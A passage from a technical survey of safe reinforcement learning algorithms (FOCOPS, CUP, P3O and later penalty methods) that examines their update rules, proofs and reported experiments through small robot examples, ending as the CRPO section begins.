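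Belouadah and colleagues also argue that projections like the one in FOCOPS mainly enforce feasibility and do not preserve the optimum of the original constrained problem. This seems too strong for FOCOPS. Suppose training settles, so that neither the network nor $\nu$ changes. The KL term has zero gradient at the current policy, so the gradient of $J-\nu J_C$ must also be zero. And $\nu$ can stay constant below its cap only if the cost is exactly at the limit, or if $\nu$ is zero and the cost is under the limit. These are the standard first-order conditions for an optimum of the constrained problem. The harder part is getting training to settle when $\nu$ reacts late. Published scores conflict on how well FOCOPS performs in practice.

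## CUP: improving the policy first, then projecting it back under the cost limit

FOCOPS weighs reward against cost inside a single target policy, whereas CUP first improves the policy for reward alone, then moves it by the smallest amount that brings its estimated cost back under the limit. PCPO works in the same order, but CUP needs only gradients. The method first appeared as Conservative Update Policy, in *CUP* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2022). *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2022) later renamed it and revised much of the theory, but the scores on the original five tasks stayed the same.

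### The two steps

The first step maximizes the reward surrogate minus a penalty for distance from the current policy:

$$\pi_{k+1/2}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho^{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\big[A(s,a)\big]-\alpha\sqrt{\bar D_{KL}(\pi_k\,\|\,\pi)}.$$

The second step, the projection, finds the nearest policy that passes a cost test:

$$\begin{aligned}\pi_{k+1}=\arg\min_{\pi}\;&\bar D_{KL}(\pi_{k+1/2}\,\|\,\pi)\\ \text{subject to}\;\;&J_C(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho^{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_C(s,a)\big]+\beta\sqrt{\bar D_{KL}(\pi_k\,\|\,\pi)}\le d.\end{aligned}$$

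The square roots come from the analysis behind CPO, in which a surrogate's error is at most proportional to the square root of the KL divergence. The $\beta$ term therefore allows for error in the cost surrogate. If $\beta$ is large enough to cover the worst case, every policy that passes the test has a true cost under the limit. The stricter version of CPO's update includes the same kind of allowance.

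To solve the second step, Yang and colleagues attach a multiplier $\nu$ to the constraint and take gradient steps, updating the policy to lower the combined loss and $\nu$ to raise it.

The square root makes the size of the first step hard to control. With $\alpha=0.6$, the best update for the three-speed robot is no change at all, but with $\alpha=0.55$ it raises the probability of fast from 0.2 to 0.58. Near the current policy, the square root and the gain in reward both grow in proportion to the size of the change, so $\alpha$ determines whether a small step raises the objective, however small the step is. A plain KL penalty grows with the square of the change, so a small enough step toward higher reward always raises the objective.

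The same example shows that the square root is not a convex function of the policy. The argument that the multiplier solves the projection exactly assumes a convex constraint, so it holds for $\beta=0$ but not in general for $\beta>0$.

### When the two steps give the FOCOPS update

Suppose the first step uses a plain penalty, $\lambda\bar D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)$, and the projection uses $\beta=0$ and measures divergence in the same direction, from the new policy to the old. The first step then multiplies each action's probability by $\exp(A/\lambda)$, up to normalization. The projection multiplies the result by $\exp(-\mu A_C)$, where $\mu$ is its multiplier. Together they give

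$$\pi_{k+1}(a|s)\propto\pi_k(a|s)\exp\Big(\frac{A(s,a)-\lambda\mu A_C(s,a)}{\lambda}\Big),$$

which is the ideal policy of FOCOPS with $\nu=\lambda\mu$.

For the three-speed robot with $\lambda=1$, the first step gives the same policy as FOCOPS with $\nu=0$, which has a cost of 0.418. The projection then gives the same policy as FOCOPS with $\nu=0.68$, which has a cost of 0.3.

CUP measures its divergences in the opposite direction, from the old policy to the new. If only the projection's divergence is reversed, the robot ends with probabilities of 0.230, 0.348 and 0.422 for fast, medium and slow, and a reward of 0.404 instead of 0.407. So handling reward and cost separately makes little difference when both steps are exact. The larger differences come from the approximations in the practical algorithm.

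### Generalized advantage estimation

The theory so far treats advantages as known, but algorithms have to estimate them. They train a second network $V(s)$ to predict the return from each state, and then compare each step with the prediction:

$$\delta_t=R_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t).$$

If $\delta_t$ is positive, the step turned out better than $V$ predicted. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2016, adds up these errors from the current step onward, with shrinking weights:

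$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge0}(\gamma\kappa)^l\,\delta_{t+l}.$$

(Papers write the GAE parameter as $\lambda$. It is $\kappa$ here because $\lambda$ already stands for a multiplier.)

With $\kappa=0$, the estimate uses a single step and relies on $V$ to predict the return after it. It has little noise, but any error in $V(s_{t+1})$ directly affects the advantage. With $\kappa=1$, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the discounted return the agent received minus $V(s_t)$. This removes the dependence on later predictions but includes all the randomness of later steps. Values in between accept some bias in exchange for less noise. The cost advantage has its own GAE estimate, built from a network that predicts cost.

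FOCOPS already used GAE in its experiments, but CPO's bound does not include it. Yang and colleagues wanted surrogates whose theory matched what people computed, and they describe their analysis as the first rigorous extension of the surrogates to GAE.

The CUP paper addresses a gap in the theory of surrogates that use GAE, but CPO's theory already covers the case where $V$ is exact. In that case, the TD errors after the first step average to zero under the old policy, so GAE equals the true advantage on average for every $\kappa$. Using GAE in CPO's surrogate therefore leaves its value unchanged, and CPO's bound still applies. Belouadah and colleagues' 2026 method takes this approach, putting GAE estimates into a CPO-style cost surrogate with no extra correction. Theory is missing for the case where $V$ is inexact, which is the source of GAE's bias. The general theorem in the CUP paper allows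 any function in place of $V$, but the bounds behind the algorithm use the exact value function.

### The GAE bound and the number of states

For an old policy $\pi$ and a new policy $\pi'$, the published bound on cost simplifies to

$$J_C(\pi')\le J_C(\pi)+\frac{1}{1-\tilde\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho^{\pi}_{\kappa},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[\hat A_C(s,a)\big]+m\,\frac{2\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\bar D_{TV},$$

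$$\tilde\gamma=\frac{\gamma(1-\kappa)}{1-\gamma\kappa},\qquad m=(1-\kappa)\big(1+\gamma\kappa(|S|-1)\big).$$

Here $\bar D_{TV}$ is half the total absolute difference between the two policies' action probabilities, averaged over states, and $|S|$ is the number of states. The distribution $\rho^\pi_\kappa$ resembles the usual distribution of visited states but gives extra weight to the starting states when $\kappa$ is positive. The quantity $\epsilon_C$ is at least as large as its counterpart in CPO's bound, because it averages the absolute values of the prediction errors.

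At $\kappa=0$ we get $\tilde\gamma=\gamma$ and $m=1$, and the states follow their usual distribution. If the divergence is $\delta$, Pinsker's inequality then bounds the last term by $\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\epsilon_C/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is the error term in CPO's bound.

For any $\kappa$ strictly between 0 and 1, $m$ grows with the number of states. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\kappa=0.95$, the values in the experiments, the error term is smaller than CPO's for up to 21 states, but 47 times as large for 1,000 states. A robot whose position and speed vary continuously has infinitely many states, so the bound is infinite and uninformative for every task on which Yang and colleagues tested CUP. The bound depends on the number of states because their proof sums the policies' differences over every state instead of averaging them over the states the agent visits.

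The first version had a different error term, with $|1-2\gamma\kappa|S||A||$ in the denominator, where $|A|$ is the number of actions. A very large number of states made this error small. In that version, Yang and colleagues also claimed that their bound was tighter than CPO's by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ at $\kappa=0$. The published version drops this claim and matches CPO's bound instead.

At $\kappa=1$ the published bound fails outright, because $m$ is then zero and no error term remains. Consider a robot that first picks one of two corridors and then decides whether to go fast. It incurs a cost of 1 only if it goes fast in the crowded corridor. The old policy picks the crowded corridor half the time and goes fast there half the time, at a cost of 0.25. The new policy raises both probabilities to 0.6, at a cost of 0.36. (Discounting would shrink all these costs by the same factor.)

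With $\kappa=1$, the surrogate covers only the starting state, so it includes only the robot's change of corridor and gives an upper bound of 0.30 on the new cost. The general theorem behind the bound also includes the change of speed and gives 0.35. This is still too low because it omits the interaction between the two changes, as the robot now goes fast more often in a corridor that it also enters more often.

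The mistake is in the proof of that theorem. GAE uses several future steps, at which the two policies reach different states. The proof corrects for the new policy's actions at those steps but takes the states from the old policy, with no error term for the substitution. At $\kappa=0$ there are no later steps, so the problem does not arise. For any larger $\kappa$ the proof is incomplete, and by continuity the bound itself fails for values just below 1.

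### Why a smaller β is less safe

Yang and colleagues conclude from their main safety theorem that CUP becomes safe as $\alpha$ and $\beta$ go to zero. The theorem bounds the new policy's cost by $d$ plus an error proportional to $\beta$, so the error vanishes as $\beta$ goes to zero.

Their own cost bound leads to the opposite conclusion. Take $\kappa=0$, where the bound is sound, and write $E=\sqrt2\,\gamma\epsilon_C/(1-\gamma)^2$ for the size of the possible error per unit of $\sqrt{\bar D_{KL}}$. A policy that passes the projection's test has a surrogate cost of at most $d-\beta\sqrt{\bar D_{KL}}$. Adding the possible error gives

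$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\le d+(E-\beta)\sqrt{\bar D_{KL}(\pi_k\,\|\,\pi_{k+1})}.$$

At $\beta=0$, this bound includes the whole error. A larger $\beta$ lowers the bound, and once $\beta$ reaches $E$, the policy is guaranteed to be under the limit.

Suppose the corridor robot's cost limit is 0.35 and the first step proposes the new policy. At $\kappa=0$, that policy's surrogate cost is exactly 0.35, so the projection with $\beta=0$ leaves it unchanged, although its true cost is 0.36. With any positive $\beta$, the projection would reject it.

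The proof in Appendix G multiplies the error term by $\beta$ when it applies the cost bound, but the bound has no such factor. Without the factor, the argument gives only CPO's guarantee, $d+E\sqrt{\bar D_{KL}}$, for every $\beta\ge0$. This guarantee approaches $d$ if the updates become small, but letting $\alpha$ go to zero removes the penalty that keeps them small. The proof that reward does not fall by much uses the same unsupported factor, with $\alpha$ in place of $\beta$.

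Appendix G also assumes that the projection leaves the policy no further from $\pi_k$ than the first step did. This relies on $\pi_k$ being feasible. If $\pi_k$ is over the cost limit, the projection may have to move the policy further from $\pi_k$.

### What the practical algorithm computes

The practical algorithm uses neither square root. Its first step is PPO's clipped objective on the reward advantage. (The printed pseudocode subtracts a constant from the surrogate where it should take a minimum, but the accompanying equations define the usual clipping.) The projection then minimizes, over the same batch of data,

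$$\bar D_{KL}(\pi_{k+1/2}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)+\nu\,\frac{1-\gamma\kappa}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_k}\Big[\frac{\pi_\theta(a|s)}{\pi_k(a|s)}\hat A_C(s,a)\Big].$$

This version drops the $\beta$ term, which was the allowance for error. The cost term is not clipped, so only the KL term keeps the policy from moving too far. With the settings from the experiments, the fraction in front of the cost term is 5.95.

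CUP updates the multiplier with the same rule as PPO-Lagrangian. Yang and colleagues derive this rule as Zhang and colleagues did for FOCOPS, by setting the surrogate's predicted change in cost under the new policy to zero.

There is less reason for this approximation in CUP than in FOCOPS, where the missing term is an average over an ideal policy that no network represents. When CUP's projection begins, the network already represents $\pi_{k+1/2}$, so weighting each cost advantage by a probability ratio in one pass over the batch would estimate how much the first step raised the cost.

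For the three-speed robot, the clipped first step raises the cost from 0.26 to 0.312. The multiplier's rule uses only the old cost, which is under the limit, so $\nu$ stays at zero. The projection's loss is then just the distance from $\pi_{k+1/2}$, which is already zero, so the cost stays at 0.312. If the rule had used the estimate from the batch, the excess would have been 0.012 and $\nu$ would have risen at once. In practice, then, the projection applies a penalty whose size depends on past violations, with the same delay as in PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS, and does not guarantee that even the estimated cost is under the limit.

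It is also unclear which version of the first step produced the published scores. The appendix describes clipping, but its table of settings lists no clipping coefficient for CUP and uses the same values as for FOCOPS, 1.5 for $\lambda$ and 0.02 for the trust region. The sensitivity tests cover both the clipping width and $\alpha$, which belongs to the square-root penalty.

### The 2022 experiments

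Yang and colleagues tested CUP on five MuJoCo tasks from the FOCOPS experiments and four from Safety Gym. Each run lasted 500 iterations of 5,000 steps and used networks with two hidden layers of 64 units. The table gives the average reward, with the average cost in brackets. The last four rows are the Safety Gym tasks, in which a simple "point" robot or a wheeled car reaches goals or presses buttons.

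| Task | Cost limit | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO | FOCOPS | CUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 103 | 1012 (112.5) | 1030 (120.8) | 1663 (101.3) | 1744 (99.1) |
| Hopper | 83 | 1010 (83.3) | 876 (76.6) | 1688 (102.3) | 2026 (80.0) |
| Swimmer | 24.5 | 35.6 (54.9) | 18.8 (42.1) | 28.2 (26.5) | 33.4 (23.3) |
| Humanoid | 20 | 322 (22.9) | 327 (26.1) | 543 (20.0) | 1067 (19.9) |
| Humanoid-Circle | 50 | 243 (41.2) | 238 (43.6) | 713 (47.7) | 769 (48.2) |
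| Point, goals | 25 | 16.2 (21.8) | 21.3 (39.0) | 12.5 (34.7) | 23.7 (24.7) |
| Point, buttons | 25 | 4.7 (30.4) | 17.7 (69.6) | 8.4 (18.6) | 19.5 (26.7) |
| Car, goals | 25 | 19.9 (29.6) | 33.0 (30.5) | 17.7 (25.5) | 27.4 (30.8) |
| Car, buttons | 25 | 0.4 (16.2) | 5.8 (93.9) | 9.5 (19.6) | 12.1 (29.4) |

On every MuJoCo task, CUP was under the cost limit and earned more reward than any other method that was also under it. Its clearest win is on Hopper, where it earned 20% more than FOCOPS, which was well over the limit. The lead on Humanoid-Circle is less certain because the gap of 56 between CUP and FOCOPS is smaller than CUP's reported spread of 64. On Humanoid, CUP's average of 1067 has a spread of 266.

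CUP's safety results are weaker in Safety Gym, where it finished over the cost limit on three of the four tasks, including by 23% on the car task with goals and 18% on the car task with buttons. On both button tasks, FOCOPS earned less reward but stayed under the limit. For the point robot with buttons, the paper's discussion reports that CUP earned a reward of 21.27 "within the safety region", but the table beside it lists a reward of 19.52 and a cost of 26.67, which is over the limit. The number of runs is also unclear, because the paper reports three random seeds for the Safety Gym learning curves but ten in the table's caption.

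The comparison may also have put PPO-Lagrangian at a disadvantage, because its multiplier was capped at 1, compared with 2 for CUP, FOCOPS and TRPO-Lagrangian. As with FOCOPS on HalfCheetah, the low cap may partly explain why PPO-Lagrangian's cost on Swimmer was more than twice the limit. FOCOPS and CPO scored far lower on Humanoid here than in the FOCOPS paper.

In the sensitivity tests, costs stayed near the limit when Yang and colleagues varied $\alpha$ and, on Swimmer, when they varied the limit from 10 to 30. They did not vary the GAE parameter in any of the tests. Every method in the comparison, including CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, used GAE with $\kappa=0.95$ for both reward and cost, so GAE cannot explain CUP's higher scores.

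## P3O: replacing the constraint with a fixed penalty inside the PPO loss

The multipliers in PPO-Lagrangian, FOCOPS and CUP rise only after a violation has appeared in the data. Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization (P3O) avoids this delay by giving up the learned multiplier. It adds a penalty with a fixed weight $\kappa$ to PPO's loss, and the penalty applies only when the estimated cost of the new policy exceeds the limit. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the method and argued that a finite weight is enough to recover the solution of the constrained problem. (Linrui Zhang, the first author, is not the Zhang of the FOCOPS paper.)

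### The loss, term by term

P3O starts from the cost constraint in CPO's update. Multiplying it by $1-\gamma$ and moving everything to the left gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r A_C\big]+(1-\gamma)\big(J_C(\pi_k)-d\big)\le 0,$$

where $r$ is the probability ratio and the average runs over the old policy's data. The first term predicts how much the update will change the cost. The second is the current policy's excess over the limit, which is negative if the policy is feasible. The factor $1-\gamma$ puts both terms on the same scale, so with $\gamma=0.99$ an excess of 5 counts as 0.05.

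P3O clips the first term, which gives the cost loss

$$L_C(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(rA_C,\;\mathrm{clip}(r,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)A_C\big)\big]+(1-\gamma)\big(J_C(\pi_k)-d\big).$$

The reward loss $L_R$ is PPO's clipped objective with its sign reversed. The complete loss, which the network minimizes, is

$$L(\theta)=L_R(\theta)+\kappa\max\big(0,\,L_C(\theta)\big).$$

The penalty $\kappa\max(0, L_C)$ is zero while the cost loss $L_C$ is negative, so P3O's update is then the same as PPO's. When $L_C$ is positive, P3O adds $\kappa$ times the gradient of the cost loss to the gradient of the reward loss. The same formula applies whether or not the current policy is feasible, so P3O needs no recovery step. Each further constraint adds another penalty term of the same form.

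### How the cost clip works

P3O takes a maximum where PPO takes a minimum because cost should be low. The table shows whether the penalty raises or lowers an action's probability when the hinge is active.

| | Ratio below $1-\epsilon$ | Ratio inside the band | Ratio above $1+\epsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive cost advantage | no push | push down | push down |
| Negative cost advantage | push up | push up | no push |

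The penalty thus treats a costly action as PPO treats one with a negative reward advantage.

The clipped cost loss takes the maximum of the clipped and unclipped terms, so it is always at least as large as the unclipped loss. If $L_C\le0$, the cost surrogate is therefore within the limit too. But the clipped loss can overestimate the cost, sometimes by a lot. For the three-speed robot, the best policy (fast with probability 0.125, medium with 0.875) has a cost of exactly 0.3, but the clipped loss puts it 0.057 over the limit because all three ratios are far outside the band.

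The P3O loss accounts for the new policy's cost, and the robot's first update shows the benefit. With $\kappa=1$, the loss is lowest when the probabilities of fast, medium and slow are 0.224, 0.376 and 0.400. This policy has a cost of 0.299 and a reward of 0.412, compared with 0.312 and 0.42 for clipped PPO.

### Why a hinge needs only a finite weight

Suppose a policy is at the cost limit. Exceeding the limit by a small amount $x$ increases the reward by about $\lambda x$, where $\lambda$ is the optimal Lagrange multiplier. A hinge penalty with coefficient $\kappa$ subtracts $\kappa x$, so if $\kappa>\lambda$, the penalty outweighs the extra reward.

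A squared penalty, $\tfrac{\beta}{2}x^2$, is very small when the excess $x$ is small. Exceeding the limit therefore improves the objective until the penalty's slope, $\beta x$, reaches $\lambda$, and the policy ends up $\lambda/\beta$ over the limit. A logarithmic barrier, which adds $\tfrac1t\log(d-J_C)$ to the reward, makes the policy stop short of the limit because the added term tends to $-\infty$ there. The barrier is also undefined for an infeasible policy. The overshoot shrinks as $\beta$ grows and the gap below the limit shrinks as $t$ grows, but neither reaches zero.

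Here are the best policies for the three-speed robot under each penalty, without clipping.

| Penalty | Weight | Cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | $\beta=10$ | 0.363 | 0.602 |
| Squared | $\beta=100$ | 0.306 | 0.566 |
| Logarithmic | $t=100$ | 0.284 | 0.553 |
| Hinge | $\kappa=1$ | 0.300 | 0.5625 |

A penalty is called exact if it gives the constrained problem's solution at a finite weight. The hinge is exact because it has a kink at the limit. The drawback is that the kink makes the gradient jump there, and the best policy usually lies at the limit.

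The hinge is also closer to the Lagrangian methods than it looks, since

$$\kappa\max(0,x)=\max_{0\le\lambda\le\kappa}\lambda x.$$

P3O therefore acts like a Lagrangian method whose multiplier jumps straight to its cap, $\kappa$, when the cost is too high. If $\kappa$ is too small, P3O fails for the same reason that a multiplier cap of 1 left HalfCheetah over its limit in the FOCOPS tests.

### The exactness proof and its two weak points

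Zhang and colleagues state that if $\kappa$ is at least as large as the largest optimal multiplier, the penalized and constrained problems have the same solutions. Their theorem concerns the unclipped losses, averaged over the new policy's own states. Let $\bar\pi$ solve the constrained problem, with a single multiplier $\lambda$. Then for any policy $\pi$,

$$\begin{aligned}L_R(\pi)+\kappa\max(0,L_C(\pi))&\ge L_R(\pi)+\lambda\max(0,L_C(\pi))\\&\ge L_R(\pi)+\lambda L_C(\pi)\\&\ge L_R(\bar\pi)+\lambda L_C(\bar\pi)\\&=L_R(\bar\pi).\end{aligned}$$

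The first line uses $\kappa\ge\lambda$, and the second holds because a hinge is never below its argument. The third requires $\bar\pi$ to minimize the Lagrangian $L_R+\lambda L_C$. The last uses complementary slackness, which means that either the multiplier is zero or the cost is exactly at the limit. Since $\bar\pi$ is feasible, its penalty is zero and its penalized loss is $L_R(\bar\pi)$, so no policy has a lower penalized loss.

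This shows that the constrained solution also solves the penalized problem. The paper argues the converse by contradiction, supposing that an infeasible policy minimizes the penalized loss. But every inequality in that argument allows equality, so there is no contradiction when $\kappa=\lambda$. When $\kappa>\lambda$, the first line is a strict inequality for any infeasible policy, and the proof works.

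The three-speed robot, whose multiplier is 0.625, shows the difference:

- With $\kappa=0.5$, always going fast scores $1-0.5\cdot0.7=0.65$, which beats the 0.5625 of the best feasible policy. The robot ends up with a cost of 1.
- With $\kappa=0.625$, always going fast also scores 0.5625, as does every mixture of fast and medium that goes fast at least one time in eight. The loss can't tell feasible policies from infeasible ones.
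- With $\kappa=1$, only the best feasible policy scores 0.5625.

The third line of the proof is harder to repair. Zhang and colleagues justify it by saying $\bar\pi$ satisfies the first-order optimality conditions, but for a neural network these conditions only guarantee that the gradient of the Lagrangian is zero at $\bar\pi$, not that $\bar\pi$ is its global minimum. If we could choose action probabilities freely, we could close this gap using the linear-programming form of the problem, but a network may not be able to represent the policies this argument needs.

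Suppose the robot's network could only pick a single speed, not randomize between speeds. Its best feasible choice is medium, with a reward of 0.5. At $\kappa=0.7$, which is above the multiplier of 0.625, always going fast has a higher penalized score of 0.51. Medium scores higher only once $\kappa$ exceeds 0.714. A finite weight still works in this case, but the multiplier no longer determines how large it has to be. For networks, the guarantee is only local. Under standard second-order conditions, a local solution of the constrained problem is also a local minimum of the penalized loss once $\kappa$ exceeds its multiplier.

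Clipping also changes the threshold that $\kappa$ must exceed. In the robot's first update, once medium has reached the edge of its band, moving probability away from fast lowers the clipped reward by 0.65 for every 0.74 it cuts from the cost, so the threshold is 0.88. With $\kappa=0.7$, the first update would exceed the cost limit exactly as PPO does.

### Choosing κ

The practical loss takes its states from the old policy. For $m$ constraints, Zhang and colleagues bound the resulting error in the loss by

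$$(1+\kappa m)\,\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon\sqrt{2\delta}}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\delta$ is the KL divergence between the two policies and $\varepsilon$ is the new policy's largest average advantage, for reward or any cost, in any state. Each surrogate contributes the error from CPO's bound, rescaled by $1-\gamma$. A hinge never changes faster than its argument, so it doesn't enlarge the error, but $\kappa$ multiplies it. For small steps, the error thus grows like $\kappa m\sqrt\delta$.

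The bound is too loose to be informative at the settings used in the paper's experiments. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\delta=0.01$ and $\kappa=20$, it comes to $294\varepsilon$ for one constraint, but the error can't exceed $42\varepsilon$ anyway, because every average advantage lies between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ regardless of which states it is averaged over. With the same $\gamma$ and $\kappa$, the bound falls below $42\varepsilon$ only when $\delta$ is less than about 0.0002.

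The bound's dependence on $\kappa$ is more useful. Call the bound $E$, and assume that the best feasible policy lies within the trust region. Minimizing the estimated loss instead of the true one can then lose up to $2E$ of the reward surrogate, a loss that grows in proportion to $\kappa$. Applying the exactness argument again limits the excess cost to $2E/(\kappa-\lambda)$, which approaches a constant as $\kappa$ grows. A weight that is far too large therefore puts reward at greater risk than safety.

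Noise in the cost estimates leads to the same conclusion. Suppose each batch allows only one small step, so that the penalty is on in some batches and off in others. The pushes from the reward and the penalty balance, on average, when the penalty is on in a fraction $\lambda/\kappa$ of the batches. For the three-speed robot with $\kappa=20$, this fraction is 3%, so the policy's cost has to be well under the limit. With 100 choices per batch, it would be about 0.26. With $\kappa=1$, the fraction is 62.5%, and the cost would settle slightly over the limit, at about 0.309.

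Nobody knows $\lambda$ in advance, so Zhang and colleagues offer two ways to set the penalty weight $\kappa$. The algorithm in their paper multiplies $\kappa$ by a constant factor after every gradient step, up to a maximum. In their experiments, they fixed $\kappa$ at 20 and normalized the advantages.

### Normalized advantages and the public code

Normalizing a batch of advantages subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation. This helps because $\lambda$ depends on the units of reward and cost. If we multiplied all the robot's rewards by 100, $\lambda$ would rise from 0.625 to 62.5, and with $\kappa=20$ the robot would go fast all the time. Dividing the reward loss by the standard deviation of the reward advantages, and the cost loss by that of the cost advantages, makes the threshold for $\kappa$ 0.61 whether or not the rewards are multiplied by 100.

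This works only if the excess $(1-\gamma)(J_C-d)$ is divided by the same number as the cost advantages. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether they did this. If only the advantages are divided, the hinge switches on in the wrong place. The robot has 0.04 of room under its limit and cost advantages with a standard deviation of 0.38, so the hinge would allow the cost to rise by only $0.38\cdot0.04=0.015$. If the robot were 0.04 over the limit instead, the hinge would switch off after a reduction of only 0.015. The mismatch disappears when the cost is exactly at the limit.

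The P3O implementation in OmniSafe has a different problem. With normalization on, the library divides the reward advantages by their standard deviation but only subtracts the mean from the cost advantages, so these stay in units of cost. Its penalty, however, is

$$\kappa\max\big(0,\;\mathbb{E}[rA_C]+\bar C-d\big),$$

where $\bar C$ is the average cost of recent episodes. The cost term has no clip, and the factor $1-\gamma$ is missing. At $\gamma=0.99$, the current excess therefore counts 100 times as much as it should against the predicted change.

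If the policy is 5 under its limit, the penalty in the published loss switches on when the weighted cost advantage averages 0.05. In the library, that average has to reach 5, which is very unlikely in a small update, so the penalty will almost certainly stay off for the whole update. If the policy is 5 over the limit, the penalty stays on throughout for the same reason. Whether the penalty applies therefore depends on the costs of recent episodes, and P3O can no longer stop at the limit in the middle of an update.

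Belouadah and colleagues ran P3O in OmniSafe with $\kappa=20$, and other researchers have adapted the same code, so a poor score for "P3O" in later comparisons may partly reflect the missing factor.

### The 2022 experiments

Zhang and colleagues built P3O and FOCOPS on the code that Ray, Achiam and Amodei released with Safety Gym, and ran each method with five random seeds. AntCircle is a version of the circle task from the CPO paper. In PointGather, a simple robot collects apples and should avoid bombs. The table gives the average reward, with the average cost in brackets.

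| Task | Cost limit | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO | FOCOPS | P3O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntCircle | 50 | 189.8 (27.7) | 214.5 (57.7) | 232.1 (34.5) | 253.9 (46.2) |
| PointGather | 0.5 | 3.49 (0.48) | 3.11 (0.73) | 3.14 (0.51) | 4.57 (0.51) |

On AntCircle, P3O's reward was 9% higher than FOCOPS's, but their 95% confidence intervals overlap, and FOCOPS's cost was almost a third below the limit. The PointGather result is stronger, with P3O's reward 46% higher at the same cost, though both average costs were slightly over the limit. PointGather is a mild test of the constraint, because each bomb also reduces the reward by 1, which gives even unconstrained PPO some incentive to avoid bombs.

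Zhang and colleagues also varied $\kappa$ and report stable results over a wide range. When they changed the cost limit on AntCircle, the cost settled close to each new limit.

One navigation task had two constraints, with a limit of 25 on the cost of entering hazards and 20 on the cost of hitting pillars. Training with only one penalty kept the penalized cost under its limit but left the other uncontrolled. With both penalties, P3O met both limits but got less reward than with either alone. The pillar constraint was easy to meet at first because the robot rarely reached a pillar, but it became harder as the robot learned to move faster. The test compared P3O only with PPO and P3O's single-constraint versions, so it doesn't show whether P3O handles several constraints better than other constrained methods.

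In the last experiment, three agents had to reach three targets without colliding. They shared one reward and one cost, but each saw only its own observations. P3O raised the total reward while limiting collisions. It achieved higher reward and fewer collisions when the value estimates, which are needed only during training, could use all three agents' observations.

### Later exact penalties

Later researchers have changed the shape of the penalty or restored a multiplier alongside it. Others have applied a hinge penalty to language models, as described below.

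Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, object that P3O gives the agent no reason to stay clear of the limit until it has crossed it. Their method, IP3O, keeps the linear penalty above the limit but replaces the flat part below it with a curve, so the slope no longer jumps at the limit. For a cost loss $x<0$, the penalty is $\eta\,\alpha(e^{x/\alpha}-1)$, where $\eta$ has the same role as $\kappa$. This penalty is negative, so the agent earns a bonus for being under the limit. The bonus levels off at $\eta\alpha$, which keeps the agent from giving up all reward for more safety.

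The smooth curve costs IP3O its exactness. Hazra and colleagues claim that the method has the same solutions as the constrained problem whenever $\eta\ge\lambda$, but below the limit the slope of the penalty is $\eta e^{x/\alpha}$, and it balances the reward at

$$x=-\alpha\log(\eta/\lambda).$$

With $\eta>\lambda$, the policy's cost therefore stays below the limit. For the three-speed robot with $\eta=1$ and $\alpha=0.1$, the cost is 0.253 and the reward is 0.533. The proof fails for costs below the limit because it relies on the bonus being smaller than $\lambda|x|$, which does not follow from the bonus leveling off.

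IP3O is better understood as a hinge with a built-in safety margin, and the experiments fit this view. With $\alpha=0.1$, agents on HalfCheetah and Humanoid earned more reward but often broke the limit, while with $\alpha=0.5$ they complied much better. IP3O had the fewest violations on the speed-limit robots and on a second set of simulated tasks, and came close to the best on Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. Hazra and colleagues chose a different $\alpha$ for each of the three sets of tasks and adapted the competing methods, including P3O, from OmniSafe.

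In *PPO-EAL*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) combine a learned multiplier with a squared penalty on any excess. They criticize P3O for needing a very large or infinite weight, which is true of squared and logarithmic penalties but not of a hinge. Their method relies mainly on the multiplier to enforce the constraint. For the three-speed robot with $\beta=10$, a multiplier of 0.6 reduces the excess to 0.0025, compared with 0.0625 with no multiplier.

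Ding and colleagues also claim exactness for any multiplier close enough to the right one. The robot is a counterexample. With a multiplier even slightly above 0.625, always choosing medium scores best, with a cost of 0.2 and a reward of 0.5. The squared term does nothing here because the policy is under the limit. Still, the squared term responds immediately to a violation, which a multiplier alone can't do. CSPO similarly uses a squared penalty, scaled by how steeply the cost changes.

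*Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (FCPO; Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the hinge but gives the excess its own variable and uses a multiplier to make that variable agree with the estimated cost. The algorithm updates the policy, the excess and the multiplier in turn, several times per batch. The updates keep the multiplier between zero and the hinge's weight $\sigma$, which serves only as a cap.

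That should make the exact value of $\sigma$ unimportant once it is large enough, and the test results are mostly consistent with this. As $\sigma$ rose from 5 to 40, the reward on Ant stayed between 3145 and 3192. On the point-robot goal task, the reward fell from 20.8 to 18.9, and the cost exceeded the limit of 25 at every value of $\sigma$ tested.

Sun and colleagues report very poor results for P3O, including almost no reward on the two goal tasks and a cost of 286 on Humanoid, where the limit was 25. They blame the lack of a trust region, which they say makes the penalty weight hard to tune. However, P3O does use clipping, and the published algorithm stops an update when the KL divergence gets too large. The scores also come from training with a single random seed, and the P3O entries for one task are identical to CPO's, including the standard deviations, probably because of a copying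 error.

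## CRPO: switching between reward updates and cost updates without a multiplier

Constraint-Rectified Policy Optimization (CRPO) uses no weight on the cost, unlike PPO-Lagrangian, FOCOPS and CUP, which learn one during training, and P3O, which needs one chosen in advance. If the current policy is over the cost limit, the next update aims only to lower the cost. Otherwise, it aims only to raise the reward. Xu, Liang and Lan (2021) proved in *CRPO* that this rule approaches the best feasible policy, and they describe this as the first such guarantee for a method without multipliers.

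### The switching rule

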